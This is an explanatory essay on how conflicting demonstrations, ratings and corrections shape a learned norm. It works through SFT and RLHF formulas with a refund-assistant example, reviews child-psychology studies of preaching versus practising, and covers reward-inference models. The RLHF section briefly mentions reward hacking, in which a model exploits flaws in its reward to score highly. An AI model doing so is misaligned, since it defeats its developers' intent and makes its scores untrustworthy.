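# Demonstrations, rewards and corrections that disagree about a norm

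## Three ways to teach a norm and how they can disagree

A norm is a standard for what one should or should not do in a kind of situation. For example, one should knock before entering, or check the order before promising a refund. People teach norms to children, new colleagues and now machines in three main ways. They can demonstrate the right behaviour, reward or score what the learner does, or correct the learner's mistakes. Each of these is a channel through which a teacher's signal reaches a learner.

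Most learners receive signals through several channels, and the signals may disagree. An office handbook may describe one way of handling complaints while the bonuses go to staff who handle them another way. A new employee will still settle on some behaviour. Which channel prevails depends partly on the teachers and partly on how the learner processes each signal. That processing is hard to observe in people, but in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it is a training procedure that engineers chose and wrote down, so one can work out from the procedure what a given disagreement should produce.

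### What each channel leaves out

A demonstration is an example of behaviour for the learner to imitate. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classifies the kinds of feedback found in 141 papers and calls demonstrations absolute, meaning that they don't refer to anything the learner has done. That makes them poor at conveying prohibitions. If no agent insults a customer in a hundred transcripts, there may be a rule against insults, or the agents may never have been tempted. Demonstrations also mix the norm with the demonstrator's habits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer a machine to adopt, and that an observer generally cannot infer people's goals from their actions with any certainty.

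A reward is a number that scores behaviour without showing an alternative. An agent whose reply scores 3 out of 10 doesn't know what would have scored higher, or even whether anything would have. It can only find out by trying something else.

For language models, the reward usually comes from comparisons. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, creating a preference pair. The pair contains no instruction, and both responses may be bad, so it belongs with reward, as evidence about the score the rater is assumed to have in mind for each response. Kaufmann and colleagues note that each comparison gives little information, so a model fitted to comparisons can credit the wrong feature. For example, the careful reply that raters pick over a hasty one may also be the longer of the two.

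A correction changes or comments on something the learner has just done, showing or explaining what was wrong. It is more specific than a score, but it doesn't state how widely it applies. A manager who strikes a joke from one email may object to that joke, to jokes in emails to that client, or to all jokes. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, found that language models overgeneralize, applying feedback in situations it wasn't meant for, even when the feedback does state its scope. Models with a sentence such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" in their prompt also applied it where it was irrelevant.

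The channels overlap. A supervisor's rewritten answer can serve as a demonstration (write this) or as a comparison (this is better than that), and Kaufmann and colleagues cite work that treats it each way. The choice matters because only the comparison keeps the mistake. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) extends the use of comparisons. When a person takes over from a robot, the method compares the corrected behaviour with what it replaced. It also compares the robot's actions leading up to that moment with one another, on the assumption that the timing of a takeover is informative as well as the correction itself.

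### The refund example

Suppose a company wants its support assistant, a language model, to check an order before promising a refund. The company has three kinds of training data. The first is 100 transcripts of human agents, and in 80 of them the agent promises the refund before checking. The second is a set of ratings in which 75% of raters prefer a reply that checks first to one that promises first. The third is a set of the assistant's drafts edited by a supervisor, who deletes the promise only on large orders.

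Most of the demonstrations go against the norm, and most of the ratings support it. The corrections are harder to classify. Deleting a promise does not add a check in its place. The untouched drafts on small orders are also ambiguous, because where feedback is voluntary, as Metz and colleagues observe, a learner can take its absence for silent agreement. The supervisor may have approved of quick promises on small orders, or nobody may have read those drafts.

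### How each signal changes a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes the model as a policy, a rule for choosing the next step in each state, and training methods as different ways of changing that policy.

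Demonstrations do so through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the example responses. It minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here *N* is the number of demonstrations, *x*ᵢ is the prompt in the *i*-th demonstration, and *y*ᵢ is the response demonstrated for that prompt. The model gives this response probability π_θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) after the prompt, where θ denotes the model's adjustable parameters. The sum Σ runs over all the demonstrations, and dividing by *N* gives the average. The logarithm of a probability is negative or zero, so the minus sign makes the loss large when a demonstration is improbable.

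The formula does not measure whether a demonstrated response was a good thing to write. If we sort the refund replies into two kinds and *p* is the probability of promising first, the average loss is −0.8 log *p* − 0.2 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0.8. A model that fits the transcripts perfectly will therefore promise first in 80% of its replies. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why one might not want this. A model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but should not assert it in half of its answers.

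Ratings act through a different procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set out the classic sequence. Contractors wrote demonstrations for SFT, on a set of about 13,000 prompts. They ranked the model's outputs on a further set of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model, a network that predicts which output a labeler would prefer. In the last stage the language model answered some 31,000 prompts and learned to raise its score from the reward model. The objective of that stage is to maximise

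$$\operatorname{mean}\big[\,r_\phi(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here *x* is a prompt and *y* is a response, which this time the model itself produces, and the mean is over many such pairs. The reward model, which has its own parameters φ, gives the score *r*_φ(*x*, *y*). The second term penalizes drift from the reference model π_ref, which is usually the result of SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift. It is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the current model's responses, and it is zero when the two models agree. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty.

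The penalty limits how far the language model can drift during training. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the reward model is accurate only for text resembling what it was fitted on, and that without the penalty the language model may collapse into a few high-scoring answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which the model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward. Most RLHF implementations still use the penalty as of 2026, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which Lambert still updates.

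For conflicts between channels the penalty has a consequence that its purpose does not suggest. Since the reference model comes out of SFT, the demonstrations go on exerting a pull throughout the reward stage. The size of the pull is easy to calculate, because the best possible policy under the objective has a known form:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

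π* is that best policy, *a* and *b* are any two responses to the same prompt, and *r* is the reward of each. The odds between the two responses start from their odds under the reference model, and the gap in reward multiplies them up or down.

Now put in the refund figures. The usual model of preferences, named after Bradley and Terry, ties the share of raters who favour one reply to the difference between the two rewards, and a 75% share corresponds to a difference of log 3, or about 1.1. The odds of checking first against promising first are then (0.2/0.8) × 3^(1/β). At β = 1 the assistant checks first in 43% of replies, so the transcripts still have the upper hand. At β = 0.5 the figure is 69%. At β = 0.1 the assistant promises first about once in 15,000 replies. The balance tips at β ≈ 0.79. The transcripts and the ratings are the same throughout, and an engineer's setting decides which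 of them the assistant follows. (The figures describe the exact optimum, which real training only approaches. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, seeks the same optimum from the pairs without a separate reward model.)

The two procedures also treat a minority differently. If 20% of the transcripts show a behaviour, a model trained on them with SFT shows it 20% of the time. Under RLHF with a loose tie to the starting model, the model almost never makes the quick promise, even though 25% of raters liked it.

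Corrections have no standard formula. The company can use the supervisor's edited drafts as new demonstrations in SFT, or it can pair each edited draft with its original and treat the edit as preferred. In the first case, training raises the probability of the edited text, and the promise becomes less likely only because probabilities must sum to one. In the second, the calculation includes the deleted promise directly, as part of the less preferred draft. The edits cover only large orders, so the effect on small ones depends on whether the model associates the change with order size or with refunds in general. Neither formula has a term that determines which.

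In SFT, the model also learns from somebody else's text. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the known weakness of such imitation, in which a small error takes the model into a situation that the demonstrators never met, and errors then compound. RLHF scores what the model itself writes, so it can correct the mistakes the model actually makes. But it has little to reward where the reference model almost never produces the right behaviour. An assistant with 20 check-first transcripts in 100 will produce examples to reward, but one with none might not.

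### Five sources of conflict

The refund figures do not reveal why the channels disagree. At least five explanations fit them, and they call for different remedies.

Noise is the most benign source of disagreement. Raters slip, misread and get tired, but collecting more labels averages out these errors. The InstructGPT labelers, whom OpenAI had screened and trained, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Two raters drawn at random from the refund example would agree 62.5% of the time, so they are somewhat more divided than the InstructGPT labelers. Tidy simulations tend to hide noise. *QuickLAP* (2025), a system that learns from physical corrections and spoken comments together, did nearly as well on simulated comments alone, but real users gave contradictory inputs and worded things loosely.

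A biased channel errs in one direction, and more data reinforces the error. Perhaps the agents in the transcripts promised early because their managers timed the calls. Perhaps the raters favour long or expert-sounding answers, which Metz and colleagues list as a known bias. They also note that bias is hard to measure when human feedback is the only source of reward. Measuring it requires an independent reference, such as cases where the right answer is already known.

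Sometimes both signals are correct but apply to different cases. For example, the supervisor may think that only large orders need a check, while the raters may have seen only large orders. The signals then seem to conflict only if the learner misjudges the scope of one of them. A learner can also misjudge the scope of a single piece of feedback, as when a rater scores a whole conversation but is reacting to one sentence in it.

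Different teachers may want different things. Suppose a quarter of the raters sincerely believe that a fast promise is good service. Their pooled labels look exactly like those of a uniform group in which everyone errs a quarter of the time, and the Bradley–Terry calculation returns the same log 3 for both. Only records of who gave which label could distinguish the two cases. With those records, it is possible to model each teacher's preferences instead of choosing between them. *LEMUR* (2026) fits a separate reward model to each teacher. Its simulated locomotion task had two teachers who weighted two goals differently, and the researchers widened the difference from 60/40 against 40/60 to 90/10 against 10/90. For both teachers, the method achieved more than 0.9 of the return from training on the true rewards. This solution is less useful to a company that has a single refund policy.

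Finally, the norm may have changed. If the company introduced the checking rule last spring and the transcripts are older, they accurately record a standard that no longer holds, and having many of them is no reason to give them weight. A milder change occurred in the InstructGPT project. Labelers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations because, according to the paper, this was what the researchers really cared about. A label could therefore be correct by the training standard and wrong by the later one.

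### Three measures of dominance

Dominance means that when channels conflict, the learner behaves as one of them teaches. It has no meaning until one says how to measure it, and researchers measure it in at least three ways.

The simplest measure is behaviour in trained situations: how often the assistant checks first when given refund requests like those in its training material. Large and small orders should be counted separately, because a combined count can't distinguish a correction that worked perfectly within its scope from one that half worked everywhere.

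A separate question is how the assistant behaves in situations the training material didn't cover. For example, does it still check before committing the company when a customer asks for a replacement or a goodwill credit? A lesson can also spread too far, which Stephan and colleagues test for with three kinds of prompt. If the instruction is to answer Python coding questions with code only, a request to write a queue in Python is in scope and a question about the Haitian revolution is out of scope. A question about C++ libraries is near-scope, meaning that it looks similar but the instruction doesn't apply. The near-scope prompts are the most informative because a model that had learned a crude rule, such as "code only, whenever programming comes up", would pass the other two kinds.

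The norm also may or may not persist if the company later trains the assistant on product manuals or another batch of old transcripts. The order of the training stages matters. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that developers typically train on demonstrations first and preferences second, and that information present only in the demonstrations may be forgotten or never used. Lambert's *Lecture 10* is, according to its full title, about why reinforcement learning generalizes and why SFT forgets. The first claim is about new situations and the second is about persistence, so evidence for one doesn't settle the other.

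A single system can follow the raters in some tests and the transcripts in others. After preference training, the assistant might check first on nearly every refund request but still promise replacements as freely as the agents in the transcripts did. It might also return to early refunds after one more round of SFT on the old transcripts. A test that covered only refund requests on the day training ended would suggest that the raters' preferences had clearly overridden the transcripts.

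## Children told one standard and shown another

In the 1960s, psychologists began testing how children respond when an adult's words and actions conflict. In a typical experiment, an adult teaches a child one standard, follows a different one in front of the child and leaves, and the experimenters record what the child does next. Children usually do what the adult did when the experiment is about giving to charity and the test comes within minutes. The adult's actions predict the child's less well when children decide how much to reward themselves, and they only partly explain what one researcher found on returning two months later.

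Telling a child the standard in advance is neither a demonstration nor a reward, and it differs from a correction because the child hasn't done anything yet. The difference from correction is less clear when the adult teaches by commenting on the child's own play, as in the earliest experiment below. The tokens in these games are prizes the children take for themselves, so they are not a reward signal from the teacher.

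### Rules for rewarding oneself

Mischel and Liebert (1966), in *Effects of Discrepancies between Observed and Imposed Reward Criteria on Their Acquisition and Transmission*, had a woman and a child take turns at a bowling game. It looked like a game of skill, but the experimenters controlled the scores. The players helped themselves to tokens when they thought a score deserved one. With one group of children, the woman took tokens only for high scores and held the child to the same standard. With a second group, she took tokens only for high scores but let the child take them for lower ones. With a third, she took tokens for low scores but allowed the child them only for high ones. Each child then played without her.

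Children kept to the strict standard best when the adult had both followed it in her own play and taught it to them. When her play and her teaching differed, children tended towards the more lenient standard, whichever of the two it came from. Children who were allowed to be lenient with themselves generally were, even after watching an adult play strictly. Children held to a strict standard by an adult who was lenient with herself often slipped towards her standard. The idea that example outweighs teaching explains the second result but not the first. A simpler explanation for both is that the children wanted tokens, and the disagreement between teaching and example gave them an excuse to take more.

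Rosenhan, Frederick and Burrowes (1967), in *Preaching and Practicing*, tested every combination of strict and lenient teaching and example, including the one Mischel and Liebert had left out, an adult who is lenient in both. They called adults self-indulgent if they demanded high standards of the child but kept low ones themselves, and child-indulgent if they did the reverse. As in the earlier experiment, children followed the strict standard most closely when they had both heard it and seen it practised. Teaching and example both strongly affected whether children internalized the norm, or adopted it as their own, but teaching was "clearly the stronger determinant".

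This is the best-known evidence against the saying, but the ranking comes from the abstract of the 1967 report. The abstract gives no rates, so it shows which influence was stronger but not by how much. Later writers usually cite the journal article, Rosenhan, Frederick and Burrowes (1968), *Preaching and Practicing*, whose subtitle describes the conflict as "channel discrepancy". The report's abstract doesn't show whether the article ranks the two influences the same way.

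Children with a self-indulgent adult were the most likely to break the strict norm, as one would expect if they were copying her, but they were also the most likely to break the lenient one. Imitation can't explain the second result, because the adult neither taught nor demonstrated taking a token for a score too low even for the lenient standard. Rosenhan and colleagues suggested that violations may depend partly on how much the child gets and how that compares with what others get. On this view, children who have watched somebody enjoy prizes that they themselves weren't allowed feel less bound by any rule. Consistent with this, children with a child-indulgent adult, who allowed them more than she took for herself, broke the lenient norm least.

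### Preaching and practising generosity

In Bryan and Walbek's *Preaching and Practicing Generosity* (1970), children watched an adult win prizes in a game and either give some to charity or keep them all. The adult also spoke, sometimes in favour of giving and sometimes in favour of keeping. When the children's own turn came, the amount they gave depended on what the adult had done and little on what the adult had said, though the talk did affect what they thought of the adult.

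Rushton (1975), in *Generosity in Children*, used a similar game with 140 children aged 7 to 11 and tested them again after eight weeks. Seeing a generous example made children more generous in the immediate test, but preaching had no detectable effect until the second test. The two tests show this delay but can't establish its cause. A child who has just seen somebody drop tokens into a charity box can copy that person, and may need a general principle only once the memory has faded.

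Teaching did well in the self-reward games and badly in the charity studies, but the word "teaching" referred to different things in the two. In the self-reward games, the adult set a standard for the child's own play. In the charity studies, the adult said what people in general ought to do, and the child was free to treat this as somebody's opinion. The temptation also differed, since a child who copies a lenient standard gets more tokens, whereas a child who copies a generous example ends up with less. That makes the effect of example on giving harder to dismiss than the shift towards leniency in the bowling game.

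But example also has limits. White (1967), in *The Elicitation and Durability of Altruistic Behavior in Children*, compared children who only watched an adult give with children who watched and could then practise giving, and with others whom the experimenter made practise. White measured what they gave in private, both straight afterwards and several days later, and concluded that watching was not enough by itself when the stakes were reasonably high. A child who copies a gift of a few tokens may therefore not copy one that requires a real sacrifice.

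Some kinds of preaching work better than others. In *Content of preachings and power of the model/preacher*, Eisenberg and Geisheker had adults talk to third- and fourth-graders about sharing, using an appeal to empathy, an appeal to norms, or a neutral message. The appeals to empathy raised the amount that children gave anonymously. So when preaching fails in a study, the reason may be the particular message used.

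Outside the laboratory, talk even seems to matter more than example. America's Charities describes a study called *Women Give 2013*, which followed 903 young people, aged 8 to 19, between 2002–03 and 2007–08. Those whose parents talked to them about giving were 20% more likely to give, even after the researchers allowed for whether the household donated. This is weak evidence about cause, because the researchers didn't assign parents to talk or keep quiet, and parents who discuss charity may differ from others in many ways. Children also often can't see their parents' example in ordinary family life, and may be more likely to remember a conversation than to notice a bank transfer.

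### A group that praises what it does not do

Children get better evidence of a norm from watching several adults do the same thing than from watching one, who may just be following a habit. Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker (2014), in *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, tested 44 three-year-olds with videos of five adults getting toys out of unfamiliar boxes. Four adults used one method, and the fifth used a quicker one that left out the pointless steps. The four then smiled and said this was a great way to do it, frowned and said this wasn't how you do it, or didn't react. Each child got a turn at three boxes.

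The group disapproved only of the fifth adult, who was doing something else, although the paper's title suggests that children copied the group in spite of its disapproval. When the four frowned at the fifth adult, their actions and their reaction both favoured the group's method, so the two did not conflict. They conflicted, if only mildly, when the four praised the fifth adult for doing what none of them had done.

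In that condition the 11 children began with the group's method on 32 of 33 boxes. The figure was 31 of 33 when the group frowned and 27 of 33 when it didn't react, and the three conditions did not differ statistically significantly. In another control, three adults showed the group's method once each and a single adult showed the other method three times. Children still began with the group's method on 24 of 33 boxes.

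The children preferred to do what most adults did, even when it was slower. It is harder to tell whether they were rejecting the group's advice, because "That's a great way to do it" doesn't mean that the other way is wrong. A child could agree with the praise and still use the familiar method. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how the children evaluated the two methods, and that a reaction aimed at the child, or one from a parent, might influence a child more than a stranger's reaction to another stranger. Having the group condemn its own method would be a clearer test, but the researchers avoided this because people seldom do it.

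### An adult who breaks her word

*Do as I do, not as I say* (Corriveau, Min and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 84 children, aged 4 and 5, watched a woman take a well-known test of self-control. She could ring a bell to get one sticker at once, or wait for the experimenter to return and get two. She announced either "I should wait to get more stickers later" or that she shouldn't wait. In both cases, she then sang a song for half a minute, and for another half-minute pushed the sticker away and looked elsewhere. A second adult explained to the child that these were ways of taking one's mind off the sticker. Finally, the woman either waited until the experimenter came back or rang the bell.

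The children then took the same test alone, for up to five minutes.

| What the woman said | What she then did | Children who waited | Children who copied at least one strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| She should wait | Waited | 16 of 21 | 10 of 21 |
| She should wait | Rang the bell | 12 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| She shouldn't wait | Waited | 16 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
| She shouldn't wait | Rang the bell | 11 of 21 | 5 of 21 |

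The woman's behavior clearly affected the children. Of those who saw her succeed, 76% waited and half copied a strategy, compared with 55% and a sixth of those who saw her give in. Her words seem to have made no difference, since 28 of 42 children waited after hearing her say that she should wait and 27 of 42 waited after hearing her say the opposite. The children had not simply missed what she said, as all 16 of the other children in a pilot could recall what she had said she would do.

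But the groups were too small to rule out an effect of her words. The margin of error on the two-point difference is about 20 points either way, so that effect could be nearly as large as the 21-point effect of her actions. The evidence on copying is stronger because the gap between success and failure was much wider there.

It is also unclear what the children were copying. The woman described her own plan and never told them to do anything, so the experiment set an intention against its outcome rather than a rule for the child against the teacher's conduct. All the children saw the same two strategies, and only the ending varied. Corriveau and colleagues think the children may have used the ending to judge whether singing and looking away work. If so, they were making a sensible judgement about technique, as a child might about how to open a jar.

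*Practice what you preach* (Leonard, Garcia and Schulz, 2019) supports this reading with four experiments on persistence in 520 children of the same ages. The Society for Research in Child Development's summary, *Study* (2019), reports Schulz's view that children attend first to whether adults succeed at their goals and, if the adults succeed, also consider how hard they tried and what they said about the value of effort. What adults say can therefore matter to preschoolers, but preschoolers may have little reason to listen to an adult who fails.

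Children in Corriveau and colleagues' experiment rarely applied the lesson to a new task. The experimenter showed them a box of attractive toys and asked them not to touch until she returned. Only six children in the sample used either strategy, and all six had seen the woman wait successfully, three after each announcement. Children who had waited for the stickers were more likely to wait again, but that may reflect how patient they were to begin with.

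### What children do, endorse and pass on

Nearly all these results concern what children did, but a child can accept that a norm is right and not follow it. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, asked children aged 3 to 8 how they ought to share stickers and then gave them stickers to share. Even the youngest said that they should share equally, but the younger children kept more for themselves, as they had predicted they would. An experimenter who only asked questions would have concluded that the norm was in place by the age of 3, several years earlier than one who only counted stickers.

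House and Tomasello, in *Modeling social norms increasingly influences costly sharing in middle childhood*, looked at when the gap closes. Their 238 German children, aged 6 to 11, chose between three rewards each for themselves and an unknown child, or five for themselves and one for the other. Before choosing, some watched a video in which an adult pointed to either the equal split or the selfish option and said that it was the right thing to choose, that a rule required it, or that most people chose it. Others saw an adult point to both options without recommending either, so the researchers could check whether children simply picked whichever option the adult pointed to first.

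The statements began to affect sharing during these years. Hearing what was "the right thing" influenced children more than hearing the rule or what most people choose. These children only heard one adult describe the majority's choice and never saw it, so the result need not contradict the finding that three-year-olds followed the group. The difference between kinds of statement is also unsettled. McAuliffe, Raihani and Dunham (2017), in *Children Are Sensitive to Norms of Giving*, found that American children aged 4 to 9 responded about equally to "I think you should give" and "most kids give". House and Tomasello suspect that those children took both as instructions, because the experimenter spoke to them directly.

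Children's views of what is right can follow adults' example. Bandura and McDonald (1963), in *Influence of Social Reinforcement and the Behavior of Models in Shaping Children's Moral Judgments*, asked children which of two characters had behaved worse: one who meant well and did a lot of damage, or one who meant badly and did little. Children who heard adults judge such stories by the opposite standard to their own tended to adopt it. Praising children for judging that way had little effect without the adults' example, and added little to it. One likely reason is that a child who never voices the other judgement is never praised for it. The adults only stated opinions, so we can't tell from this study whether deeds or words shape a child's moral views.

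Mischel and Liebert also had the children teach the bowling game to another child. They generally imposed the standard they had come to use themselves. A child who had heard the strict rule but drifted to the lenient one was therefore likely to teach the lenient one, and the next child would hear it as the rule.

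## Inferring one reward function from evidence that conflicts

When a child hears one standard and sees another, psychologists can only observe how the child weighs them. Engineers who build a machine that learns from people have to specify how it should weigh conflicting signals. One method treats every signal from a teacher as evidence about the teacher's reward function, a rule that scores every possible course of behaviour and represents what the teacher really wants. When demonstrations, comparisons and corrections conflict, the learner works out which reward function best explains all of them together. The calculation requires an assumption about how reliable each teacher is, and a wrong assumption can change which kind of signal prevails.

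### Feedback as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats each piece of feedback as a choice the teacher made, even when it didn't look like one. The learner first works out what options the teacher had. For a comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown. For a demonstration, they are all the behaviours the demonstrator could have performed, although nobody lists them. When a person corrects a robot arm by pushing it, the options are all the pushes the person could have given.

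The learner then has to translate each option into behaviour, because a reward function scores only behaviour. A demonstration needs no translation. Jeon and colleagues translate a push into the robot's planned path, smoothly bent by the push with both ends kept in place. Switching a robot off translates into its path up to that moment, followed by standing still.

The last ingredient is the probability that a teacher with reward function *r* makes a particular choice:

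$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\lambda\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\lambda\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here *C* is the set of options, *c* is the one the teacher chose, and ψ(*c*) is the behaviour it stands for. The rationality coefficient λ measures how reliably the teacher's choices follow the teacher's goal. At λ = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and when λ is large the teacher almost always picks the highest-scoring option. With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model that RLHF uses for preference pairs.

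The refund example fits this form as follows.

| Signal | Options open to the teacher | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two replies on the screen | The reply itself |
| Demonstration | Every reply the agent could have written | The reply itself |
| Correction | Every edit the supervisor could have made | The draft after that edit |
| Approval or disapproval | Approve or disapprove | The assistant's reply if the teacher approves; the reply the teacher expected if not |

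The last row reflects a finding, cited by Jeon and colleagues, that people praise and punish behaviour according to how it compares with their expectations. A thumbs-down then means "worse than I expected", and somebody who expected less could give the same reply a thumbs-up.

The learner has to assume which options were available, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it may assume wrongly when nobody can observe them. Suppose the company's software had automatically inserted the refund promise in the 80 transcripts that contain one. The agents would have had no choice, so those promises would be equally probable under every reward function and provide no evidence about which one is right. A learner that assumed the agents chose freely would count all 80 as evidence for promising first.

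Later work has extended the scheme. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* replaces single choices with partial rankings, which allows for negative demonstrations, or examples of what not to do. These can convey prohibitions that ordinary demonstrations leave out. When a person corrects a robot, it is often unclear what options they were choosing between, so *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* tests several rival hypotheses about what can be inferred from the robot's behaviour just before the takeover.

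### Two hypotheses about the refund norm

Suppose the learner considers only two reward functions. Under the check-first hypothesis, checking the order first scores 1 and promising first scores 0. Under the promise-first hypothesis, the scores are reversed. The learner starts by treating the two hypotheses as equally likely.

Suppose an agent demonstrates promising first, and the learner assumes λ = 2 for demonstrations. The probability of this choice is e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, if the promise-first hypothesis is true, and 12% if the check-first hypothesis is true. The ratio of these probabilities is e², so the demonstration makes the odds about 7.4 to 1 in favour of promising first. Whenever the two scores differ by 1, a single signal shifts the odds by a factor of e^λ.

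Next, a supervisor rewrites a draft so that it checks first. The learner assumes λ = 3 for corrections, meaning that supervisors choose as they intend 95% of the time. The correction therefore shifts the odds toward checking first by a factor of e³, or about 20. The combined odds are e³/e² = e, or about 2.7 to 1 in favor of checking first.

But perhaps the supervisor was in a hurry, and the true λ for corrections is 1, which corresponds to 73% reliability. The odds should then have been e¹/e², or 2.7 to 1 in favour of promising first. So for the same demonstration and correction, the learner's assumption about the supervisor's reliability determines which channel dominates.

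The number of signals also matters, because each one multiplies the odds. An 80/20 split among the transcripts corresponds to a λ of log 4, or about 1.4. The surplus of 60 promise-first transcripts then shifts the odds by a factor of e⁸³, and the company would need 28 unopposed corrections at λ = 3 to overturn them. This calculation assumes, as Jeon and colleagues state explicitly, that the signals are independent of each other once the reward function is fixed. If all 80 agents promised early because the same manager was timing their calls, their transcripts are closer to one signal than to 80.

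A wrong λ does less harm when there is only one channel. In the two-hypothesis example, it makes the learner too confident or not confident enough, but can't change which hypothesis is ahead. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a learner using demonstrations can still rank all policies correctly with the wrong λ. Roughly speaking, it infers a reward function that is too large or too small by a constant factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged. With a second channel, that factor matters because the learner adds evidence from two sources and needs both on the same scale.

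### Estimating how reliable a teacher is

Researchers have often set λ to a fixed value, such as 1, for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues estimated it separately for each kind in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). They gave the teacher a known reward function, asked for feedback that followed it, and chose the λ that made this feedback most probable. The company could do the same by giving supervisors cases it had already settled. If they got 73% right, their λ would be about 1.

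Most of the teachers in these experiments were simulated, and the task was to navigate a grid whose coloured squares were worth different amounts. The researchers estimated λ from four known reward functions, with five pieces of feedback on each, and then inferred an unknown reward function from five more. When the teachers were very noisy, estimating λ gave much better results than assuming λ = 1, and nearly as good as using the true value. Estimating λ also gave better results in a trial with seven people, mainly for demonstrations, which the researchers had deliberately made hard to give.

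Overestimating λ did more damage than underestimating it. When a teacher makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed λ rises. In the refund example, if the learner assumes λ = 1, a single mistake cuts the odds on the true reward function to 37% of their previous value. If it assumes λ = 3, the same mistake cuts them to 5%. If the teacher never makes a mistake, the true reward function remains among the best explanations at any λ, and a low value only leaves the learner less certain than it could be. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend leaning toward a lower value when a good estimate isn't available.

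That advice is harder to follow when two channels conflict. Halving both values in the refund example reduces the odds from 2.7 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1, which still favors checking first. But lowering only one value gives the other channel more influence. If the supervisor's true λ is 3 and a cautious engineer sets it to 1, the inference favors the demonstration when it shouldn't. Ghosal and colleagues simulated such a mismatch, with a true λ of 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. Setting both to 1 overstates λ for demonstrations by a factor of ten and understates it for comparisons by the same factor. The simulated learner also chose which feedback to ask for, and the right λ was particularly important for that choice.

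Reliability also affects how much the learner can infer from each kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative kind only when λ was high. At low values, comparisons were more informative, even though λ was the same for both. For example, if one good reply scores 1 and 99 irrelevant ones score 0, a demonstrator with λ = 2 produces the good reply only 7% of the time, because there are 99 ways to go wrong. A rater with the same λ who compares it with one of the others picks it 88% of the time. At λ = 10, the demonstrator succeeds more than 99% of the time, and the demonstration is more informative because the demonstrator has rejected 99 alternatives and the rater only one.

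Estimating λ can't fully correct for a teacher's bias. Ghosal and colleagues simulated teachers who neglected the future, teachers who attended only to the most intense moments, and teachers who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Fitting λ helped with the first two biases but not with optimism and pessimism. Even where it helped, the learner often did much worse than one with an exact model of the bias. For optimistic teachers, the best-fitting λ also varied from one reward function to another, so calibrating it on known reward functions was a poor guide to unknown ones.

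*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps the formula but drops the single fixed λ that RLHF normally uses, giving more weight to comparisons that are expected to reflect the rater's preferences more faithfully. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues for going further, because the formula is only one plausible model of imperfect choice and inferring people's values accurately will require richer models.

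### Why multiplying likelihoods can fail

The likelihood of a reward function is the probability it gives to the teacher's signals. Multiplying the likelihoods from several channels is the correct way to combine them if the learner has the right model of every teacher. If one model is wrong, the product can favour a reward function that no teacher had in mind.

Suppose the learner adds a third hypothesis to the refund example, that the company wants every refund request passed to a human. The transcripts have a likelihood of 0.9 under promise-first, 0.001 under check-first and 0.05 under the third hypothesis. The corrections have a likelihood of 0.9 under check-first, 0.001 under promise-first and 0.05 under the third. The products are 0.0009 for each of the original hypotheses and 0.0025 for the third, which gives the third a probability of 58%, even though each set of data is 18 times less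 likely under it than under the hypothesis that fits that set best. If both models of the teachers are right, this conclusion is sound, because only the third hypothesis explains both sets of data tolerably well. But if the agents promised early because somebody was timing them, the conclusion is an artefact of a wrong model of the agents.

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes the general problem with multiplying the probabilities from two sources that conflict because of misspecification. Every candidate reward function is very improbable according to at least one source, so all the products are tiny. Rescaling them to sum to one then magnifies differences that may mean nothing.

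Whether more channels help depends on which one the learner has misjudged. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) multiplied likelihoods from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops, using neural networks to make the calculation feasible. The method has no hand-set weights for the four channels, but it assumes a noise level for each, which works much like a weight, as the refund example shows.

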